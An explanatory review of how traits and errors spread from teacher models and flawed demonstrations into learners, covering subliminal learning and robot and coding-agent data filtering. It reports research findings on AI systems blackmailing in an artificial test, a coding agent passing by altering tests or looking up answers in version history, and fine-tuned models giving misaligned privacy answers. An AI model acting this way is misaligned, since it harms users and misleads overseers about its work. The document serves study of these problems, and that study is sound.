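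The team couldn't find out how the students picked up the habit. The actions in the surviving plans were milder than those in the control's plans, so copying them should have made the students more cautious. The filter removed all the plans for some jobs and left only 22 to 52 of the 60 prompts, so the student could have learned something from which prompts were missing, even if every remaining plan was harmless. But with the two larger Qwen models, the filter kept most of the data and the students still learned the habit.

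### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the original model, on the remaining answers without the instruction. The student often names the owl when asked for its favorite animal.

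The transferred trait can be a skill as well as an arbitrary preference. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered unrelated requests, and fine-tuning a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%.

The effect is inconsistent, though. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method worked to a meaningful degree in only one of the four models tested. The effect can also depend on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. In one configuration, the students named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as training, and 12.9% when it used none. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

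Nief and colleagues blame LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. Feng and colleagues disagree. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, their student named cats 87% of the time when they trained the smallest add-on, but only 3% when they trained the whole model. With 500,000 sequences, training the whole model also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a smaller dataset had much less effect than adding new sequences. So even if every example looks clean, more data from the same teacher can make the student more likely to adopt its bias.

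Researchers have proposed several explanations of how numbers can transmit a teacher's preference. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed that some words and numbers are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of particular numbers, and vice versa. Simon Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the effect persists without the entangled numbers. They traced it to rare points in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

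Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a certain direction, and that training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Reversing that shift removed more than half of the student's preference for the animal. Different models represent concepts in different directions, which would explain why the effect seldom transfers between different models.

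Dang and colleagues mention a more general possibility, that training on a teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ. For an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) measures how strongly the output responds to each parameter. One training step of size η on the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between this change and Δ is

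Δ · ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η|J(x)Δ|²

which can't be negative. No such step moves the student away from the teacher, even if x is a list of numbers. But this doesn't guarantee that any particular habit comes along, and it applies only if the two models started from the same parameters.

### Traits that cross between models

Other traits pass between models with different starting points, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the only explanation. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data, with answers written by a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash acquired two of that model's traits, doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in an artificial test. It did not acquire them when fine-tuned on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts.

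Deleting the prompts most relevant to each trait barely reduced that trait. For the first trait, these were the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates, and for the second, the 540 whose answers involved roleplay. Keeping the prompts but substituting Olmo's answers removed both traits.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) found much the same with open models. Training on answers from a teacher in Google's Gemma family that almost always blackmails in the test raised an Nvidia model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the roleplay prompts left the rate at 26%, but replacing their answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%. The student apparently infers the missing behavior from the teacher's other answers unless it has good examples to learn from.

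### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in released products. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI traced many of them to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality that was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

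OpenAI then found that a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problems in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

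OpenAI infers from these measurements a feedback loop in which the reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often, and its answers then become fine-tuning data that strengthens the habit. This is plausible, and the words in GPT-5.5's data show that the last step could have happened. But OpenAI reports no comparison between models trained with and without those examples, so it's unclear how much they contributed to the increase. Its remedy doesn't settle the question either, because the company both removed the reward and filtered the data.

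### When a quirk grows, holds or dies out

A simple recursion shows what such a loop needs in order to grow. Let pₜ be the share of answers with the quirk in generation t. Developers select some of these answers to train the next generation, and an answer with the quirk is s times as likely to be selected as one without it. If the next model copies the selected answers' frequencies exactly, then

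pₜ₊₁ = s pₜ / (1 + (s − 1)pₜ)

Each generation multiplies the odds of the quirk by s, so the quirk becomes more common if s is above 1, stays equally common if s equals 1, and dies out if s is below 1. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general version in which people choose among many outputs at a time. Retraining then multiplies each output's probability by e^reward and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so s is e raised to the difference in reward between outputs with the quirk and outputs without it. Ten rounds of retraining have the same effect as one round of reward optimization with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/10.

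Developers can slow this growth by mixing in data without the quirk. If selected model answers make up a share c of the training data, the right-hand side of the recursion is multiplied by c. A rare quirk then grows only if cs is above 1, and it levels off at (cs − 1)/(s − 1). In the table, the quirk starts in 0.1% of answers.

| Selection factor s | Model answers in the data, c | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
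|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 0.16% | 0.26% | 0.67% |
| 1.1 | 80% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.0% | 9.3% | 57% |
| 2 | 100% | 3.1% | 51% | 99.9% |

With 20% clean data, a factor of 1.1 is too small to sustain the quirk, but a factor of 2 eventually raises it to 60%. OpenAI reported how often its reward favored creature words but not by how much, so its figures don't give a value for s.

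The number of options also limits how fast a quirk can spread. If people pick one output from each set of K, a rare quirk can become at most K times as common per generation, however much they like it. With four options, it can't become more common if model answers make up less than a quarter of the data and the rest is free of the quirk. Ferbach and colleagues prove a related bound for mixtures that keep reusing data from the original source. With four options and 20% selected model answers, the model's KL divergence from that source never exceeds ln 4, or about 1.4 nats.

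Real students copy imperfectly, which tends to weaken a quirk that nobody selects for. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a subliminal trait through ten generations of models. The first teachers showed it in every answer, their students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate. If a rare quirk declined at that pace, a selection factor of about 1.11 would offset the loss. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation did not show the trait at all, but a trace of it remained in the models' internal activity.

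*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested seven traits and found that most persisted or faded when models trained on their predecessors' outputs. Traits grew reliably only when the same model kept training through every cycle, using a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers. This fits the recursion, since the preferences supply the selection. But selection by people may not be necessary. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that repeated self-training amplifies a model's existing biases if its learning approximates Bayesian inference, because each new generation again favors outputs that were already likely under the model.

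Sampling each teacher's answers at a low temperature can have the same effect as selection, and the effect compounds over generations. After three generations at a temperature of 0.5, a mistake that starts in 40% of answers falls to 4%, while one that starts in 60% rises to 96%.

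## Filtering, weighting and correcting demonstrations

Suppose 100 of 100,000 recorded steps are unsafe. An engineer deletes every step flagged by a detector that catches 95% of the unsafe steps and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. This removes 95 unsafe steps and about 2,000 safe ones. Five unsafe steps remain, and the unsafe share of the dataset falls from 0.1% to about 0.005%.

The five unsafe steps that remain are unlikely to be a random sample of the original 100. Suppose 90 of the 100 are obvious, such as dropping the kettle, and ten look like ordinary work. A detector that catches every obvious one and half of the others catches 95% overall, and the five it misses all look like ordinary work. The 95% may also be too high, because engineers can measure it only on mistakes that somebody has already recognized.

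The mistake rate at a particular decision depends on which mistakes the detector misses. Filtering would cut the rate of kettle swings with a seated guest from 62.5% to about 8% if the detector missed them no more often than other mistakes, but the rate would stay at 62.5% if the five missed steps were the five kettle swings.

Even if filtering leaves only five records of an unsafe action, a greedy clone will take that action every time if no other action has as many records at that decision. An offline reinforcement learner may also choose the action if it earns more reward and clears the support threshold, although a pessimistic learner would reject it if the advantage were small. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm drops a rule after a single violation, so filtering 100 violations down to five doesn't help. A student model can pick up a habit from its teacher's other outputs even when no unsafe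 example remains.

False alarms also remove good data. If each run has 200 steps, the dataset holds 500 runs, and a flawless run has only a 1.8% chance (0.98^200) of passing without a false alarm. Discarding every run with a flagged step would leave about nine of the 500. Deleting only the flagged steps would lose far less data, but detectors tend to flag unusual steps, so the 2,000 steps lost to false alarms could include most of the recoveries and other rare, correct actions.

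### Dropping demonstrations that disagree

Labeling unsafe steps takes work, so several methods look for errors without labels. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, assume that correct demonstrations outnumber incorrect ones and resemble each other more. Their method, BED, gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1 and trains a policy at the same time. In its basic form it minimizes

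Σ wᵢ × (average squared error on demonstration i) + k(mN − Σ wᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the weight of demonstration i, N is the number of demonstrations, m is the share the engineer believes is correct, and k sets how strictly the weights must add up to mN. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to lower the weights of the demonstrations that the policy predicts worst. The full version also penalizes demonstrations whose path through the task differs from the average. At the end, BED rounds the weights to 0 or 1, and engineers train a new policy on the demonstrations with a weight of 1.

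To test it, Sojib and Begum collected 1,200 demonstrations from 15 people who had never worked with robots. The participants steered a simulated or real robot arm by tilting a phone. Some struggled but finished the task, and others failed. The table shows the results of replacing 20% of a set of correct demonstrations with failed runs.

| Task | Success, all runs correct | Success, 20% failed runs | Success after BED | Failed runs BED missed |
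|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 99% | 71% | 90% | 1 of 20 |
| Move a can | 69% | 59% | 67% | 4 of 30 |
| Place a square nut | 57% | 23% | 52% | 7 of 20 |
| Close a drawer (real robot) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2 of 14 |
| Move a spoon (real robot) | 100% | 20% | 100% | 1 of 20 |

Clumsy runs that did finish the task were almost as harmful. On the nut task they lowered the success rate from 57% to 25%, and a filter that only checks whether the task was completed would have kept them.

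BED did worst on runs in which an expert handled the can skillfully but deliberately did the wrong thing with it. It missed 13 of those 30 runs. The kettle swing is closer to these runs than to a beginner's fumbling. It is also only one decision in 200, and BED averages the error over the whole run. If the policy expects the kettle to pass 60 centimeters from the guest, a swing at 5 centimeters adds only as much to that average as being 3.9 centimeters off at every step.

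BED could even make things worse when a guest is seated. A policy trained with squared error learns to pass at about 26 centimeters, which is closer to the swings than to the careful passes. The careful passes then have 2.8 times the squared error of the swings, so the careful runs look like the faulty ones at that decision.

Rare failures are also hard to filter out without losing good demonstrations. When only 15 of 150 can demonstrations were bad and BED had no estimate of that number, it missed five of them. With the estimate set to 30, it missed only one, but removing 30 demonstrations would discard 16 good ones along with 14 bad ones. Each result comes from a single dataset, so chance may explain some of the difference.

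### Weighting people and actions

Instead of dropping whole runs, a learner can trust some demonstrators more than others. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, present ILEED, which needs to know who recorded each demonstration but not who is skilled. It learns which skills each situation requires and how good each person is at them, and combines the two into an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1. If there are |A| possible actions and π* is the good policy that everyone is trying to follow, a demonstrator takes action a with probability

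ρπ*(a) + (1 − ρ)/|A|

With ten actions, one of them right, a demonstrator with expertise level ρ = 0.8 takes the right action 82% of the time and each wrong one 2% of the time. ILEED searches for the policy and expertise levels that together make the recordings most likely. A demonstrator whose actions often conflict with the policy being learned gets a lower ρ, so their recordings influence it less.

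On robomimic's human demonstrations of the nut task, ILEED averaged 66.4% success over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for a strong cloning method. The gain was largest for small groups of similar skill, such as the two "Worse" operators (39.3% to 46.7%). With all six operators, whose skill varied most, both methods scored 78.0%, which is a little surprising because ILEED is designed to exploit such differences.

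In these tests each person had a single skill level. Beliaev and colleagues let skill vary by situation only in a simulation with three tasks in a row and three demonstrators, each an expert at one task. When the demonstrators followed the expert policy 1% of the time on the other two tasks, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When they followed it half the time, ILEED scored 0.86, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.90.

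ILEED models poor skill as uniformly random error, which fits occasional slips but not habits. If most operators swing the kettle past guests, ILEED includes the swing in its estimate of the good policy and rates an operator who avoids it as unskilled. If one AI system recorded all the demonstrations, ILEED has no other demonstrator to compare it with.

Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations (BCND), which Sasaki and Yamashina published in 2021, weights individual actions. It trains a group of policies, then trains again with each recorded action weighted by the probability that the previous policies gave it, and repeats. A clone that keeps a table of states learns the demonstrator's action frequencies in the first round, their squares in the second, and their fifth powers in the fifth (each rescaled to sum to one). The fifth round is the same as sampling from an ordinary clone at a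 temperature of 1/5. A 1% slip practically disappears, and the probability of the kettle swing rises from 62.5% to 93%.

BCND has had mixed results in other teams' tests. Sojib and Begum tested it on three simulated walking robots, with five noisy demonstrations out of 25. It did worse than ordinary cloning on all three, while BED did better. They also report that BCND did very poorly on their human demonstrations, but they didn't tune it for those tasks, and the cloning method they compared it with used a more capable kind of policy.

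Other methods get their weights from people. In 2019, Yueh-Hua Wu and colleagues proposed 2IWIL, in which people give confidence scores to a subset of the data and a classifier predicts scores for the rest. This works better for common faults than for rare ones. If people score 100 of the 1,000 tea runs, chosen at random, there is a 59% chance they will see none of the five dangerous swings, which would leave the classifier with no example of one to learn from. Training also requires interaction with the environment.

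A small set of trusted demonstrations can replace the scores. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, first asked what happens when a learner clones expert and non-expert runs together without weighting them. Let η be the share of expert runs (not the mistake rate here). The clone's loss relative to the expert is then, up to a constant factor, at most

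(1 − η) × (expert's reward − other demonstrators' reward) + |S|H² ln(N)/N

The second term shrinks as the number of runs N grows, but the first doesn't. If experts earn 200 points, the others earn 150, and experts recorded 10% of the runs, the first term is 45 points however much data there is. Li and colleagues prove that some tasks do have a loss of this order. But bad actions do harm in the states where the learner needs good ones, so if the other demonstrators never reach the states that experts visit, the bound is the same as for cloning the expert runs alone.

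WBCU trains a classifier to tell expert steps from the combined data, then uses it to estimate a weight for each step, which is the step's frequency in the expert data divided by its frequency in all the data. A step that makes up 2% of the expert data and 0.5% of all the data gets a weight of 4, and a step that experts never take gets a weight near zero. In tests on four simulated walking robots, with one expert run for each, WBCU did well with two kinds of additional data, while two earlier methods each did well with only one kind.

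The expert set has to include the decision where the mistake happens. Guests sit at the table in 0.8% of the tea runs, so 20 trusted runs under the same conditions have an 85% chance of including no guests. The classifier would then have to extrapolate from other situations to predict whether an expert would swing the kettle.

CUPID, a 2025 method by Christopher Agia and colleagues, runs a trained robot policy, records how well it does, and estimates how much each demonstration raised or lowered the result. Engineers can then remove the most harmful demonstrations. This doesn't require good demonstrations to resemble each other, but it depends on how engineers score the test runs. If they count delivered tea and reward speed, the five dangerous demonstrations may rank among the most useful. The ranking also may not carry over to another model, since Paulo and colleagues found that the most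 influential pieces of bad advice differed between language models.

### Rewriting the action

A learner can also try to correct faulty demonstrations. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* presents Counter-BC, which assumes that all the teachers mean to show the same policy and that errors make their behavior look more complicated than it is. The algorithm treats every action within a radius Δ of a recorded action as one the person might have meant, then looks for the most consistent policy within those limits. In tests that included an air hockey robot and data from 20 human demonstrators, Counter-BC learned better policies overall than methods that copied or ignored the recorded actions.

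If the operator's hand wobbles by 2 centimeters, a radius of 3 centimeters is enough to smooth out the wobble, but it does not correct a pass that brings the kettle 55 centimeters too close. With a radius of 27.5 centimeters, the algorithm could move all eight passes with a seated guest to the same distance, 32.5 centimeters. That would make the passes consistent, but at a distance nobody demonstrated. The paper proves a general version of this trade-off, in which a larger radius gives simpler policies that can depart further from what people did.

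Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, repair states as well as actions:

1. Compress the states and the actions with two separate neural networks.
2. Compare how crowded the data are around each compressed record with how crowded they are around its neighbors. Trust the half of the states and the half of the actions that stand out least.
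3. Using pairs in which the method trusts both parts, train one diffusion model to reconstruct an action from its state and another to reconstruct a state from its action.
4. Where only one part of a pair is suspect, estimate how noisy it is and repair it if necessary. Discard pairs in which both parts are suspect.
5. Clone the resulting dataset.

The experiments used recordings from well-trained policies, with noise added to 20% of the states and, independently, to 20% of the actions. When a robot arm had to pick up an object, ordinary cloning succeeded in 44% of trials and cloning from the repaired data succeeded in 91%. BCND succeeded in 53%, only slightly more than the 51% for a simple ensemble of cloned policies. On a harder task, in which a robot hand turns a block, repairing data with 40% noise raised success only from 46% to 52%.

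Chen and colleagues compare each record with its neighbors because they noticed that simpler filters can delete essential actions that are rare. A robot spends most of its time moving its arm and only a moment closing its gripper, so a filter that looks for unusual actions may delete the grasp, without which the task is impossible. Their own method also failed when they trusted too little of the data. Success fell from 91% when they trusted 50% of the data to 33% at 40% and 3% at 30%. The lost records may have included essential rare actions, and the diffusion models also had much less to learn from, since at 30% only about 9% of pairs have two trusted parts.

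As in Liu's work on corrupted records, the noise in this experiment entered after a good demonstration was over. A repair model can detect that the recorded movement doesn't match the recorded position. But when an operator really swings the kettle past a guest, the two match, so there is no corruption to detect.

### Keeping recoveries

Many filters remove recoveries along with errors. When a clumsy operator steers back from the edge of the table, the steps don't resemble those of an expert who never drifts there. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, point out that methods like WBCU give such steps almost no weight.

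The ILID method trains a classifier to recognize states that resemble those in a small expert dataset, finds such states in the imperfect data, and keeps the actions that led to them. It can therefore keep steering back from the edge, even if that action looks strange. ILID beat existing methods on 20 of 21 benchmarks, typically by a factor of two to five. But it ignores what happens on the way to the expert-like states. If the kettle swings dangerously and still arrives where it would have arrived anyway, ILID could keep the swing because it led back to those states.

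For language models that work as agents, engineers can keep the recovery and leave out the mistake. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, fine-tuned models on recordings of a larger model, Qwen3-Coder, fixing software bugs. The larger model took about 60 turns per bug on average, and even its successful recordings often contained failed commands. Step-level error masking leaves a failed step in the text that the model reads but removes it from the training loss:

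loss = −Σ mₜ ln π(aₜ | everything before step t)

The mask mₜ is 0 if step t caused an error and 1 otherwise. Suppose the agent asks to see lines 345 to 381 of a 380-line file, gets an error message, and then asks for lines 345 to 380. Training with the mask doesn't make the first request more likely, but it does make the second more likely after such an error, because the failed request and the error message stay in the context. Deleting the failed request and everything after it would lose the correction, and ordinary cloning would teach the error along with the correction.

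Masking also limits the damage from false alarms. A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate removes 2% of the safe training targets, but every run stays in the dataset with its sequence of events intact. If a state has only one recorded action, though, masking that action leaves no training target for the state, and the model's behavior there depends on what it learned from similar states or from earlier training.

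Tao and colleagues combined masking with training on easier bugs before harder ones. With both changes, a model with 32 billion parameters fixed 52.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, which was 3.8 percentage points more than without them. Adding about 4,000 recordings of failed runs, in which the larger model found the faulty file but didn't repair it, raised performance by 1.2 points. Removing some 500 low-quality successes, such as runs that passed by altering the tests, raised it by 0.6 points.

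This mask relies on signals like a failed command or a failing test. An agent sometimes runs a test it expects to fail, in order to reproduce a bug, so the mask may hide some correct steps. More seriously, a harmful action that works produces no error. Qwen3-Coder sometimes looked up the solution in the project's version history, which causes no error, so the team deleted the parts of the history that could reveal the answer before recording. The kettle swing also worked, so this kind of mask would leave it in the loss.

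### When the quality labels are wrong

Bad examples can be useful if they are labeled as bad. *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu et al., 2026) trains a robot policy on demonstrations and on the robot's own practice runs, including failures. A separate network, the critic, scores each stretch of 20 actions in the practice runs by how much it advanced the robot towards finishing quickly. The top 30% for each task are labeled "positive" and the rest "negative". The policy receives this label as input during training, so it learns both kinds of behavior and keeps them apart. In use, the label is always "positive". The policy also learns to predict what the cameras will show next, and failed runs are as informative as successful ones for learning this.

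The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with altered cameras, lighting and layouts. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Use of the practice runs | Success |
|---|---|
| All stretches, with the critic's labels | 87.0% |
| Learn actions only from positive stretches | 83.4% |
| Discard negative stretches altogether | 82.8% |
| 10% of labels flipped | 83.8% |
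| 20% of labels flipped | 82.7% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 81.7% |

Discarding the negative stretches lowered performance about as much as getting 20% of the labels wrong. The method is quite sensitive to labeling errors. Using the critic's labels instead of shuffled ones adds 5.3 points, and flipping 10% of the critic's labels removes 3.2 of those points. One reason may be that positive labels are scarce. If 30% of stretches are positive and 10% of all labels flip at random, 27% of stretches are correctly labeled positive and 7% are wrongly labeled positive, so about a fifth of the positive labels are wrong.

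Random label flips are the milder case. Zhao and colleagues warn that systematic errors on rare recovery states are a different risk and that these states need targeted checks. A critic that rewards quick completion could label every dangerous kettle swing as positive because each one delivered the tea on time. The policy would then learn the swing as good behavior, even though only a handful of labels in the dataset are wrong.

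### Adding correct examples where the learner goes wrong

Engineers can also lower a mistake rate by adding demonstrations of the correct action at the same decision. In the kettle data, three more careful runs with a seated guest would give six careful passes against five swings, and a greedy clone would stop swinging. A clone that samples its actions needs many more. After 50 additional careful runs it would still swing 9% of the time (5 in 58), and reaching 0.5% would take 992. If an offline learner rates the swing higher because it is faster, but excludes actions with less than 1% support, about 500 careful runs would exclude the swing. If the learner instead accepts any action with at least five examples, adding careful runs won't help.

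Language models may learn a harmful behavior even from data without mistakes. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* describes four small open models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data is right, such as preserving research data so that others can repeat a study. On questions about cases where it is wrong, such as keeping an app's sensitive user data, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before fine-tuning to 12–31% afterwards. Filtering couldn't have prevented this, because an AI judge had already checked the training examples and generally rejected less than 1% of them.

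Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help. Adding 50 correct answers to the kind of privacy questions the models got wrong brought misalignment back to its original level, although these answers made up less than 5% of the resulting dataset. Putting correct examples in the prompt at the time of use also worked well in most cases. The 50 examples probably had more effect than they would on a learner that only counts demonstrated actions, because the models had answered such questions properly before fine-tuning and only had to learn where the new behavior didn't apply.

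It is hard to know which 50 examples to write. The harm was confined almost entirely to one subject, so broad tests missed it. None of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. Searching for shared words isn't enough either, because the effect shrank but persisted when the researchers reworded the questions and removed the most influential words.

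The models confused the two contexts because they represented the questions similarly from the start. Questions about research data and app data have much the same structure, so fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity in a similar direction for both. The team repeated the experiment with fairness between men and women and with physical safety. The internal patterns behind the three kinds of misbehavior were almost unrelated, so a monitor built to detect one would probably miss the others. Engineers could search for questions that a model represents much like its training examples, but someone would still have to think of the app's users to write a question about them.
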